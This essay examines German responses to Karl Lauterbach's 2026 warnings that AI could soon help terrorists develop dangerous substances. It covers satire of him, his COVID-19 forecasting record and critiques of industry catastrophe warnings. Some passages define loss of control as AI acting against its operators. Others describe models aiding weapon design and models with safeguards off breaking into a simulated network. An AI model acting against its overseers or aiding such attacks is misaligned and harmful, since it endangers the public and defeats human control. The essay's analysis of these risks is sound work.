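# German reactions to Karl Lauterbach's warnings about artificial intelligence

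## What Lauterbach has said about artificial intelligence

Karl Lauterbach is a German physician, health economist and Social Democratic (SPD) politician. He was federal health minister from 2021 to 2025, and many Germans know him chiefly for his warnings during the COVID-19 pandemic. He now chairs the research committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In 2026 he spoke publicly about how terrorists might use artificial intelligence and how far Germany has fallen behind in it.

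Critics of AI warnings in Germany often call them alarmism (*Panikmache*), saying they overstate a danger and frighten people without good reason. Critics also call the warnings hype, meaning that they exaggerate what AI can do or will soon do. Much of this criticism is about AI warnings in general and does not mention Lauterbach, so whether it applies to him depends on what he has claimed.

### What a committee chair can do

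The research committee, in full the Committee for Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment, has 30 members. *Ausschuss für Forschung, Technologie, Raumfahrt und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) lists artificial intelligence, quantum technology and supercomputing among the committee's subjects, along with promoting Germany as a place to do research. The committee also works with the Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), which is run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and supplies parliament with studies on new technologies.

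Under parliament's rules of procedure, a committee chair mainly manages the committee's business rather than making policy. Lauterbach prepares, convenes and leads the meetings and carries out the committee's decisions, which gives him some say over what it discusses and when. But he has only one of thirty votes, has no authority over any ministry and cannot impose rules on AI companies. He also has no money to hand out, because the Bundestag as a whole adopts the federal budget and a committee can only make recommendations. Regular meetings are usually closed to the public, as the one on 10 June 2026 was, so the public mostly hears Lauterbach on AI outside the committee, where he speaks for himself and not for the other members.

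The committee has nonetheless put AI safety on its agenda. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026), a page dated 9 October 2026, is about an expert session, where invited specialists answer questions from members of parliament. The session's topic is AI safety in the age of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But an item on the committee's agenda is not evidence of what its chair thinks.

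### The minister's promise

As health minister, Lauterbach spoke of AI mainly as a way to improve medicine and research. At the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, he said that Germany could become a world centre of AI-based cancer research, according to *Lauterbach: Deutschland kann mit KI bei Krebsforschung an Weltspitze* on the medical news site journalmed.de. He argued that Germany's health insurers hold uniform and very rich patient data, which other European countries and the United States do not have in this form. Programs that look for patterns in disease learn from large numbers of patient records, and they learn more easily when the records share one format. He saw great international potential in combining these data with the electronic patient record, the digital file of a patient's findings and treatments.

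This claim is about the data that exist, but insurers' data are of no use to cancer researchers who aren't allowed to link them or train models on them. The federal government's technology programme, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, sets 2029 as the date for providing anonymised health data for training AI and for providing test environments in health facilities. Lauterbach's forecast for cancer research therefore rests partly on things the government has yet to build. The forecast does show that he came to the subject as an advocate of AI, though critics count him among its enemies.

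### September 2026

Much German commentary on the dangers of AI in the autumn of 2026 responds to a call from the United States. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slowdown in the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

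The German federal government said it took warnings about AI very seriously, the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk reported on 15 September in *Bundesregierung: Nehmen KI-Warnungen sehr ernst* (2026). But Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, criticized the EU's approach, though not Lauterbach, saying that Europe concentrates too much on regulation. He argued that the EU's AI Act was very complicated and that developers had not come to Europe as a result.

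A day later, Deutschlandfunk reported that calls for international regulation of AI were growing in German politics too. The report, *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), includes a photograph of Lauterbach with a caption describing him as warning of risks from uncontrolled AI.

His most specific warning appeared at about the same time, in an interview with the journalist Jochen Gaugele. The Cologne daily Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger published it as Gaugele, *Lauterbach: „KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln“* (2026), and the Kölnische Rundschau ran it under the same headline. The quotation in the headline translates as "AI can very soon develop substances that terrorists could use."

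The verb deserves attention. A chatbot that helps an amateur find and follow a known recipe is one kind of danger, and it depends mainly on what the chatbot will tell people. A system that develops a substance does part of the work of a trained chemist or biologist, possibly with a result that no one has on a list of things to watch for. Lauterbach's headline claim is of this more demanding sort. It also stops at the substance. Between a design and an attack somebody has to make the stuff, keep it stable and spread it, and a person can accept everything in the headline while doubting that these later steps have become much easier. (Editors shorten quotations to fit a headline, so one should not hang too much on a single word.)

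### November 2026

By 21 November Lauterbach had turned to Germany's own efforts, deploring the country's lag in AI and accusing the government of too little ambition, according to a report on the finance site FinanzNachrichten.de, *Lauterbach wirft Regierung zu wenig Ehrgeiz bei KI-Förderung vor* (2026). *Förderung* in the headline usually means public funding but can cover other kinds of support. Lauterbach was criticizing a government that includes his own party, the SPD, which is in coalition with Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats.

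The government wants Germany to generate 10 per cent of its economic output with the help of AI by 2030, according to the roadmap for AI in the Hightech Agenda Deutschland. An overview of the same programme also lists a fourfold increase in the number of AI start-ups between 2025 and 2030, and at least three European frontier AI laboratories by 2029, which are to develop their own models. Lauterbach's complaint makes most sense as one about the means of reaching these targets, because a laboratory that trains frontier models needs computing power, staff and a great deal of money well before the target date.

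Lauterbach's warning about AI in September doesn't contradict his call for more of it in November if the danger is that terrorists will misuse models that exist anyway, since German restraint would do little to prevent that. The two positions are harder to reconcile for anyone who thinks frontier development itself has to slow down, because three new European laboratories would add competitors to the race that Amodei wants to slow.

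### Misuse, loss of control, dependence and speed

Public argument about AI tends to run several claims together, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing.

Lauterbach has plainly said that terrorists could misuse AI. On 10 June 2026, three months before the interview, his committee submitted a technology assessment to parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on the security risks of research and the spread of biological weapons. TAB's summary, *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, describes a new security debate about whether AI could help people to develop such weapons, above all non-state actors and individuals without specialist knowledge. Parliament's own advisers had therefore already thought the worry in the headline worth a long study. This is some defence against the charge that he made it up, though it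 does not establish that the risk is high.

A separate fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and nobody can stop them. The most extreme version concerns superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks) and existential risk (a danger that could kill all people or permanently ruin humanity's prospects). The closest reference to loss of control in the September coverage is Deutschlandfunk's caption about "uncontrolled" AI. The German word *unkontrolliert* can mean either that no authority supervises a technology or that humans can no longer control it. The first meaning is more natural under a headline about international regulation, and the phrase is the editors' wording, not a quotation.

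A week later the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger published Schmitz's *Von Büroklammern bis Biowaffen* (2026), which describes five scenarios for human extinction through AI. According to the teaser, the researcher behind the scenarios agrees with "a Cologne politician". Many readers probably thought of Lauterbach, whose constituency includes part of the city. But the teaser doesn't name the politician, so it isn't enough to attribute a belief in human extinction through AI to Lauterbach. A critic of his views on superintelligence would need a better source than a caption and a teaser.

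Lauterbach's economic complaint in November was that Germany lags behind in AI. A further concern is that this lag makes the country dependent on others and vulnerable to their decisions. The usual name for the remedy is digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Germans saw an example of the problem in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). Marc Henrichmann, the Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services, immediately told the newspaper Handelsblatt that if one administrative decision in Washington can settle overnight which AI tools German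 authorities, companies and researchers may use, Germany has a critical security dependency and is open to blackmail. His remarks appear in English in osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*. By late September, members of several parliamentary groups were asking for more independence in AI as well as more safety, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Lauterbach's complaint about the lag is related to these concerns, but the warning about blackmail is Henrichmann's.

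Lauterbach's "very soon" is an undated forecast about a single ability, so it does not commit him to any view about when AI will overtake people in general. It is also the part of his September warning that his committee's own advisers at TAB support least. TAB holds that nobody can reliably assess how the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons will change, and therefore recommends continuous monitoring. Saying "very soon" implies more knowledge than that. The same uncertainty weakens the reply that there is plenty of time, and the study deals with biological weapons, whereas Lauterbach's "substances" would include poisons. Still, a reader could fully share his concern about terrorists and think he was not justified in saying "very soon" rather than "soon".

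## Mockery and the comparison with his COVID-19 warnings

The clearest mockery of Lauterbach's statements about AI came before his September warning about terrorists. PPQ's *KI-Guru Lauterbach* (2026), published on 23 July on the satirical blog Politplatschquatsch, makes fun of his call for more AI, not of a warning against it. Lauterbach had written online that he and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, agreed that Germany urgently needed its own large AI platform. Without one, he wrote, the country would lose its security and its economic future.

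### The "AI guru"

The PPQ post opens with a list of politicians from Olaf Scholz's former coalition, most of whom have left the political stage. It portrays Lauterbach as the only one holding out, like the indomitable Gaul of the Asterix comics. It calls him the Social Democrats' former "hysteria commissioner" (*Hysteriebeauftragter*) and says his party has sidelined him as chair of the research committee, a harmless position where he can do as he pleases without needless contact with reality. A picture caption says that no other backbencher is so good at using fashionable subjects to further a career, that AI is his new hobby-horse, and that the pandemic had already shown he knew how to do this. The caption also describes the picture as distemper on concrete, which suggests that the post is not meant entirely literally.

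Some of the jokes hold up better than others. "Harmless" is about half right, since a committee chair decides little but can influence the agenda. The blog's own reason for calling the job harmless is burlesque: technology assessment has become superfluous because the EU has thought of every case in advance and banned it. (The AI Act bans a short list of practices and regulates others according to risk.)

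PPQ's best criticism is of a January 2025 post in which Lauterbach wrote that Germany was catching up after 20 years of very expensive standstill in digital medicine. PPQ correctly replies that the SPD was in government for 16 of those years. Lauterbach himself had run the health ministry for the last three. This is a fair objection to how he assigns blame, but it doesn't affect whether Germany needs its own AI platform.

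Another charge is that Lauterbach came late to the subject. The author writes that he had posted about AI on X only once before early 2025, but gives no search terms or count, and the claim has so far been neither confirmed nor refuted. Lauterbach had already written more than 10,000 tweets by September 2022, according to BZB's *Doch der falsche Mann?* (2022), an article in a Bavarian dentists' magazine. A search for the German abbreviation "KI" would miss any posts he had deleted, as well as posts about algorithms or computer-aided diagnosis that don't use the term. Confirming the claim would therefore require the whole archive, though one clear counterexample would be enough to refute it.

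The blog's dates are also inconsistent. A subheading puts Lauterbach's AI debut in January 2025, but the text says he discovered the subject two and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, or about May 2025. The joke depends on the later date, when he had just lost his ministry and might have needed a new subject. In January he was still health minister and was writing about AI as a help to doctors, which is a normal topic for a health minister. As minister he also promoted AI outside X, for cancer research in Heidelberg.

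Germany could need the platform even if Lauterbach is looking for attention, as the blog guesses. That guess may be right, since a politician who has lost high office has every reason to look for it. His motive would matter more if people had to take his word for Germany's dependence on foreign models, but anyone can judge that from events such as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June.

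### How much mockery there is

A few searches for replies, parodies and columns turned up no other text mocking Lauterbach's AI statements. This is only weak evidence that Germans haven't mocked them, because search engines cover replies on X and comments on Facebook poorly. Even a hundred such replies wouldn't be enough to estimate how many Germans find his warnings ridiculous, because people choose whether to reply and one person can post many times. That would take a survey of a representative sample.

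Mockery of his other warnings is easier to find. In August 2023 PPQ ran a mock-heroic tale in which Lauterbach presents his heat protection plan on 26 June and the deadly heat ends the next day. PPQ's *Anschlussverwendung für Altkader* (2025) caricatured him as an astronaut when he moved to the research committee. In June 2026 the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit described him as "in alarm mode" again over deaths in a heatwave. The weekly's *Lauterbach sagt mal wieder Massensterben voraus* (2026) carries a picture the editors created with the help of AI, in which he looks anxiously towards the summer.

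The same blog's mockery of Lauterbach's posts about AI combines two of its running jokes, since it also mocks worries about AI that have nothing to do with him. PPQ's *Nahles akute KI-Angst* (November 2026) targets Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, whom the headline calls an administrator of fear.

Others besides satirists and the right have also called Lauterbach an alarmist. The weekly Die Zeit has called him the SPD's permanent alarmist (*Daueralarmist*) and, at another time, complimented him as a *Besser-Wisser*, a man who really does know better, as the Bavarian technical university TH Deggendorf recalled in a text about him.

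Screenshots of Lauterbach's posts may be fake. The Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama examined one from April 2022, when the Bundestag voted down compulsory vaccination. It appears to show him admitting that the reasons for the measure were mainly political. The supposed tweet had 3,085 likes, but only one screenshot of it existed, and Mimikama concluded that Lauterbach had never written it. People who thought the tweet was real took its absence from his account as proof that he had deleted it.

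### The row over emigrants

Lauterbach does sometimes delete posts, and he did so in the week of the "AI guru" piece, over a dispute unrelated to AI. He had clashed with a lobbyist and attacked high earners, and politicians from the CDU and the liberal FDP joined the dispute, according to Schmitz in *„Auf die Leute können wir verzichten“* ("We can do without those people"). The headline quotes the remark that caused the trouble. Junge Freiheit's *Lauterbach löscht seine Auswanderer-Häme und erklärt sich für missverstanden* (2026) reports that he mocked people who emigrate, removed the post after sharp criticism and said that others had misunderstood him. Politicians and business owners accused him of arrogance and of losing touch with reality.

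Junge Freiheit published its report on 23 July, the same day as the PPQ post, but there is too little evidence to connect the two. PPQ's headline may allude to the emigrants. It ends with *Dann geht doch rüber!* (roughly "Then go over there!"), an echo of what West Germans used to tell left-wing critics who seemed to prefer East Germany, and the plural verb suits emigrants better than Lauterbach. But PPQ recounts his demotion and his discovery of AI without mentioning emigrants. In any case, anger about the deleted post is not evidence of what people think of his views on AI.

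### The pandemic record

The blog mentions the pandemic in passing, but the remark points to the most serious of the four complaints, because Lauterbach's past warnings can be checked. Two of his statements are especially useful to critics.

In April 2022, four months after becoming minister, Lauterbach told the newspaper Bild am Sonntag that it was quite possible a highly contagious omicron variant as deadly as delta would emerge. "That would be an absolute killer variant," he said, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *German health minister faces criticism for killer variant prediction*. Omicron was then dominant and killed a smaller share of the people it infected than delta had. He worried that new variants were replacing old ones faster and faster, leaving less time to prepare, according to *Lauterbach waarschuwt voor nieuwe coronavarianten* (2022) from Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch institute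 for German affairs. He wanted enough vaccine for the whole population by autumn, whichever variant came, and a change in the law to allow rules such as indoor masking to return.

The virologist Jonas Schmidt-Chanasit called the term unscientific and, citing the World Health Organization, said that such a variant was very unlikely in the autumn. His colleague Hendrik Streeck said that nobody could predict how variants would develop. These objections conflict somewhat, since it is hard to call a development very unlikely if nobody can predict it. Duitsland Instituut reported that the patients' foundation Deutsche Stiftung Patientenschutz welcomed the preparations but wanted the minister to drop the "apocalyptic" predictions.

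No variant of that kind arrived that autumn or winter. Lauterbach had said only that one was possible, so its absence doesn't prove him wrong, but he deserves no credit for a forecast that no outcome could refute. He also can't argue that his precautions prevented it, because German vaccine orders and masks could reduce deaths but could hardly determine which variants evolved around the world.

Scientists were also considering new variants. A week after the interview, *Wirkungen möglicher Impfkampagnen im Herbst 2022* (Nagel, Schütte and Conrad, 2022) modelled two cases. If the virus stayed similar to omicron, a wave would follow the summer holidays and burden hospitals about as much as in April. If a variant emerged that escaped existing immunity, the wave would come when that variant entered the country, regardless of season. Escaping immunity does not necessarily make a variant deadlier,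 so the modelling supported planning but not the word "killer". In June, the government's expert council published *Pandemievorbereitung auf Herbst/Winter 2022/23* (ExpertInnenrat der Bundesregierung, 2022), which noted that widespread immunity had changed the situation since the two previous years. The council considered favourable, moderate and unfavourable scenarios, according to *Wellenreiten mit Karl*, an article on DocCheck, a website for medical professionals. Lauterbach had chosen a case from the bad end of the range and given it an attention-grabbing name.

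The second statement is a tweet of 14 August 2021, in which Lauterbach described the COVID-19 vaccines as free of side effects and asked why some people still refused them. NTD's *COVID-19 Vaccines Can Cause ‘Permanent Disabilities’* recounts how the ZDF presenter Christian Sievers confronted him with it on 12 March 2023. Lauterbach called the claim an exaggeration in an "ill-considered tweet", as translated in The European Conservative's *German Health Minister Admits “Disturbing” Vaccine Side-Effects*. He put the rate of adverse reactions at less than one in 10,000 and acknowledged that some people had suffered severe and permanent disability. Both outlets are partisan, but their accounts of the admission agree.

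When Lauterbach wrote the tweet in August 2021, he left out a risk he already knew about, apparently to persuade people to get vaccinated. In March, after Germany suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, he had told ZDF that he would have decided differently from the then health minister, Jens Spahn, and in the same answer called the complications after vaccination serious. The stol.it article *Viel mehr Tote durch Aussetzung der Impfung als durch Impfung selbst* prints the interview in full.

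It is odd evidence of alarmism, though, because here he made a danger sound smaller than it was. Together, the two statements better fit the criticism that he uses the strongest wording available to urge whatever he wants people to do than the claim that he always expects the worst.

A dispute about the official risk rating is more damaging than either, because it concerns whether Lauterbach let the public hear what his own experts thought, not just whether his forecasts were right. Journalists from the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR reported in 2024, based on internal emails, that for months in early 2022 he had stopped the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, from lowering its assessment of the danger from COVID-19. Wolfenstein (2026), in *Karl Lauterbach and the call for the next state of emergency*, cites these reports against him. According to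 the ministry, quoted in a Bundestag paper, it and the institute decided together to keep the rating at the end of February because the situation was changing fast and hospitals might be overwhelmed. The same paper cites a report in the newspaper Bild that the institute's minutes contradict this.

Other warnings by Lauterbach proved right. In the AstraZeneca interview he said that Germany was at the start of a severe third wave, and the wave came that spring. In April 2022 he agreed with the virologist Christian Drosten that there could be a summer wave, as Tautenhahn (2022) reported in a scornful blog post, *Wenn Experten raten* ("When experts guess"). On 7 July Lauterbach told parliament that the country was in a summer wave (*Zur Stärkung des Schutzes der Bevölkerung vor Covid-19*, 2022). But nine days after Tautenhahn's post, he had predicted some seasonal relief in the summer, though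 less than the year before, according to The Berlin Spectator's *Lauterbach Expects Corona Wave to Recede Temporarily* (2022). The forecast that "there could be a summer wave" is also as hard to refute as "a killer variant is quite possible", so a reader who doesn't count the killer variant warning as a miss has reason to give him only limited credit for the summer wave.

Lauterbach has since criticised some pandemic policies himself. While still minister, he called certain outdoor rules, such as the ban on jogging without a mask, *Schwachsinn* (idiocy) and the long closures of schools and nurseries a mistake, journalmed.de reported. He blamed the federal states, especially Bavaria, for going too far. He has conceded less on vaccination, which he defended against critics before the Bundestag's inquiry into the pandemic, according to the parliamentary newspaper Das Parlament.

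These cases are a handful out of thousands of statements, and people remembered them because they were striking. A proper test would collect every dated forecast Lauterbach made, define a hit in advance, and compare his results with those of other experts who had the same information. Neither his critics nor the reports of his successes offer such a test. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Pandemieaufarbeitung* (2026) reports that experts see weaknesses in crisis communication during the pandemic, but this general finding can't replace a study of one politician.

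### What a record can show about a new warning

In a column about Lauterbach's climate warnings rather than AI, the business blogger Wolfenstein makes the common argument that Lauterbach's record of warnings hurts his credibility. He writes that people who constantly sound the alarm end up like the shepherd boy who cried wolf, whom nobody believes even when the wolf comes. Wolfenstein accepts that the data on deaths from heat and air pollution are solid.

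A forecaster's warnings can be informative even if most of them are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 possible dangers are real, and a forecaster warns about 9 of those and 27 of the 90 false ones. Three quarters of his 36 warnings are wrong, yet a danger he warns about has a 25 per cent chance of being real, up from 10 per cent before he spoke. If he warned about all 100, his warnings would carry no information and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. A warning would be evidence against a danger only if the forecaster were more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones, and nobody has shown that of Lauterbach.

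A person's record is also a better guide to their claims on similar questions. Lauterbach is a physician with training in epidemiology, so his record on COVID-19 has some bearing on what he says about infectious disease, perhaps including biological weapons, but much less on how fast AI models will improve. The speaker also matters less when there is more evidence on the question itself. The committee's advisers at TAB have studied AI and biological weapons at length, and readers can weigh their findings without deciding whether to trust Lauterbach.

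Lauterbach's record does help in judging his choice of words. He has claimed more certainty than he had and given a remote possibility a frightening name, so there is reason to be wary when he says that AI can "very soon" develop substances for terrorists. But his August 2021 tweet has no bearing on whether an AI model can help to design a poison, which is for chemists and security researchers to test.

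## The charge that catastrophe warnings are exaggerated or serve the AI companies

Most German commentators who complained of alarmism about AI in September 2026 were criticising the heads of American AI companies, not Lauterbach. Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September. Over the next three weeks taz, a left-leaning Berlin daily, the digital rights site netzpolitik.org and several regional papers ran sceptical pieces. These contain three accusations against the companies, each of which could be true without the others: that they overstate the danger, that they use the warning as advertising, and that they are trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

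Schmollack (2026) makes both charges in the taz commentary *Kommt mal wieder runter!* (roughly "Calm down, will you!"). According to its introduction, tech bosses are spreading panic that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and this is "presumably" more a marketing strategy than a real danger. But a warning can serve as marketing and still describe a real danger. Someone who sells burglar alarms benefits from talking about burglaries and may well exaggerate them, but checking that requires independent evidence, such as police records, because the number of burglaries doesn't depend on the seller's motives. The commentary's headline and introduction are about the companies and don't mention Lauterbach.

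### Overstating the danger

The September commentators mostly hedge the charge that the warnings are exaggerated. Schmollack writes "presumably". Bohsem (2026) uses "seem" in the headline *Die Berichte über den Weltuntergang scheinen übertrieben* ("Reports of the end of the world seem exaggerated"), which is probably a nod to Mark Twain. The commentary ran in the Lausitzer Rundschau and the Stuttgarter Zeitung. Its headline, introduction and picture caption deal with the large AI companies and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and don't mention Lauterbach.

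Drosdowski (2026), in *Das KI-Kartenhaus* ("The AI house of cards"), starts by asking whether we must now panic, since more and more AI companies are warning about the dangers of a technology "they no longer have under control". The title hints that the answer is no. Yet Drosdowski's wording concedes a good deal to the companies, since their losing control of the technology would be a fairly good reason for alarm. Here too, the headline and introduction are about the companies and don't mention Lauterbach.

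In *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* ("Irresponsible AI panic"), published in netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) leaves open whether an AI apocalypse is imminent. He advises taking the companies seriously but not at their word, and argues that AI can do great damage even without the worst imaginable accident. He names Donald Trump, the former British prime minister Keir Starmer and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as politicians who are urging the companies on, but does not include Lauterbach among them.

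In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Andreas Dengel, who heads the Kaiserslautern site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), answers Altman's statement that "we are now in the singularity" with an argument about the technology itself. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer keep track. Dengel regards it as a long-term possibility, not an imminent one. He writes that today's systems lack continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and the ability to build lasting knowledge from experience. People still develop the better systems, which then help people develop the next ones.

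Much depends on how large a share of the work in that cycle humans still do. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor, and that makes sense only if models already contribute a lot. Dengel accepts that they help but says AI that independently builds ever more powerful AI is still far off. His list of missing abilities doesn't settle how much models contribute, because a system could lack some of those abilities and still speed up research a great deal.

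Dengel doesn't name Lauterbach, and his argument hardly applies to the warning about terrorists, because an AI can help develop a poison without a singularity. Dengel lists drug development among the things AI already does, and a program that searches for molecules with a desired effect on the body can in principle search for harmful ones.

The same goes for arguments about what machines fundamentally are. In *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview in the Austrian news magazine Profil, Sarah Spiekermann says that AI always drives with its eyes on the rear-view mirror, whereas people can sense what will matter next. Dengel adds that AI feels no empathy and bears no responsibility. If they are right, this is some comfort to people who fear a machine with plans of its own, but it doesn't address the risk from terrorists, who have their own plans and need only technical help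 from AI.

Lauterbach can be accused of overstatement, as can anyone who makes a claim, whatever they sell. But a critic has to address what he claimed. The headline of Gaugele's interview is about substances that terrorists could use, and dismissing human extinction as a fantasy does not address that. None of these authors discusses his phrase "very soon" either.

### Warnings as advertising

A warning can work as advertising only if someone finds a product more attractive because its maker calls it dangerous. This is plausible, since a program powerful enough to bring down civilisation could presumably also do ordinary office work well. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the American linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Dengel makes a related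 point about Altman, arguing that his statements shape expectations and attract investment ahead of a planned stock market listing, though Dengel is criticising a boast rather than a warning of catastrophe.

The events of September support the advertising theory only in part. On 14 September AI shares were suffering from the debate about the pace of development, according to a Rhein-Zeitung headline, *KI-Werte leiden unter Debatte über Entwicklungstempo* (2026). This counts against the idea that the warnings work as advertising to investors. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time, so the losses fell on shareholders of other companies, and one day's share prices reveal little about what customers think. Altman had also postponed OpenAI's listing, "allegedly" out of concern about the dangers of AI, according to a caption in the Lausitzer Rundschau. Postponing a listing is expensive,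 so this also counts against the theory unless he had other reasons for the delay, as "allegedly" suggests.

The sharpest jibe came from Switzerland. Vogt (2026), in *Selbstbedienung* ("Self-service"), notes that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and that his company launched Claude Opus 5.5, by its own account the most powerful AI model of all time, on 22 September. Vogt concludes that the "G" in Claude stands for *Glaubwürdigkeit*, credibility. It's a good joke and a fair point about how little Anthropic had given up by then. But the call and the launch don't quite contradict each other, since a company can want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Vogt was also writing before Amodei announced, in his November essay, that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a slowdown, though a short one.

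Commentators have also suggested motives other than advertising. Lagozinski (2026), in the taz news report *Entschleunigung mit Hintergedanken* ("Slowing down with ulterior motives"), cites experts who suspect something other than altruism. Knuchel (2026), in *Warum verbreiten Tech-CEOs die KI-Weltuntergangsszenarien?*, lists six theories of why tech bosses spread doomsday scenarios. When so many motives fit the same behaviour, it is hard to be confident in any one of them. A marketing campaign in 2026 also can't explain where the fear came from. Kilg (2026), in *Menschengecodete Krise*, pointed out in taz on 13 September that the outcry was sudden but the debate about uncontrolled systems was not new.

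The motive is even less relevant to Lauterbach, who sells no AI, but a critic could still accuse him of repeating the companies' advertising. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how chatbots came to be hyped, using company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles. Bareis found that privileged insiders and a media frenzy together drove the hype, and that the public and politicians helped carry it. A politician can do this in good faith and without profiting. But to support the charge, a critic would have to show that Lauterbach took his claim from the companies. The charge fails if he took it from the study on biological weapons that his own committee submitted to parliament, although he could still have exaggerated what he read there.

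Public bodies can also test AI models for misuse themselves, so nobody has to rely on the companies' word. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got extra starting access through a setup error. The result concerns hacking and does not show how soon AI will be able to develop substances for terrorists, but it makes it difficult to dismiss all talk of dangerous abilities as marketing.

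### Regulation on the companies' terms

Bohsem's main complaint is that the large AI companies want regulation, preferably to their own specifications, and that this could do harm. Vogt also thinks they want to cement their power. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?* starts with the puzzle of why a company would ask for rules that restrict it. It is an interview with Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets emerge.

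One possible answer is that rules cost every company money but hurt some more than others. Suppose the law requires an outside safety test that costs ten million euros. A company worth hundreds of billions will barely notice, while a start-up with eight million in the bank will have to close. The European frontier laboratories that the German government hopes for would enter the market late and be similarly vulnerable. For this argument to hold, the companies must favour rules of that type, lawmakers must adopt them, and the rules must burden newcomers more than they protect the public. The last condition depends on how the rules are written, since a test that applies only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups.

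AI companies have not always asked for rules. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that large AI companies suddenly argued against regulation after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, citing the competition with China. This could still fit the theory that catastrophe warnings serve the companies, if they oppose strict rules and welcome mild ones. But then the theory fits almost anything they do, and the only way to test it is to compare the rules they request with the rules they oppose.

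Rudl supplies some material for such a comparison. In May 2026 the EU limited the obligations for high-risk uses of AI. A year earlier the Commission had withdrawn its 2022 proposal for a directive on AI liability, which had lost out to the AI Act and a more general directive on product liability. Rudl complains that von der Leyen mentioned neither decision when she praised the AI Act as an important step towards a safety net. He also quotes Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who raised the idea of taking AI companies into public ownership because otherwise "every single one" of his customers would sue. Rudl takes this to mean that the state should carry the risk while the companies keep the profits.

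Liability is a useful test of sincerity because it makes a company pay for damage that its product causes. If a company expects its models to cause a catastrophe and still wants to avoid liability for one, the public has good reason to distrust its proposals, but no reason to think the catastrophe less likely. If anything, Rudl's argument supports stricter rules than the companies want, and a reader could accept it and share all of Lauterbach's fears. Dengel, who is much calmer about the technology, also wants binding rules and speaks well of the AI Act.

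This argument would apply to Lauterbach only if he supported rules that favour the large companies. Deutschlandfunk included a picture of him in its report on calls for international regulation, but that doesn't show which rules he wants. In July he demanded a large German AI platform, which suggests he doesn't want to favour the American companies, since the platform would compete with them.

Rudl also writes that politicians are so afraid of falling behind that they don't mind becoming the parrots of the tech bosses. He doesn't apply this to Lauterbach, and it would not fit Lauterbach's warning about terrorists. It could fit Lauterbach's complaints that Germany lags in AI, since he and the industry both want more investment. Even then, it would be unfair to call him a parrot if he is right about the lag.

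### Distraction from present harms

Some critics are more concerned with the problems that catastrophe warnings overshadow than with the motives behind them. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal FDP, argues that panic about existential risk often doesn't match what the technology can do, and distracts from biased algorithms, threats to privacy and the question of who gets to take part in using AI. Its text was published about three years after the launch of ChatGPT and does not mention Lauterbach.

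The foundation attributes the panic to money from billionaires close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They have given hundreds of millions of dollars to organisations that study existential risk from AI, which the foundation believes has influenced research, public debate and politics. It names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since gone to prison for fraud. It also objects to the movement's philosophy, which it thinks puts hypothetical future benefits above the needs of people alive today.

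The foundation's request that researchers and advisers disclose their funding is reasonable whatever one thinks of the risk. But pointing to the donors' money is as weak an argument against the risk as pointing to the companies' marketing, because people with money can pay for true research as well as false. The foundation itself names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who have warned of the risk.

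The claim about distraction is that parliaments and newspapers would do more about bias and privacy if there were less talk of extinction. The foundation's own account of events in Europe is hard to reconcile with this. It reports that EU institutions began to retreat from their digital rules only a year after adopting the AI Act, and it attributes the retreat to a mood of acceleration that spread from the United States after DeepSeek's success. On this account, fear of losing a race caused the retreat, after fear of extinction had already faded.

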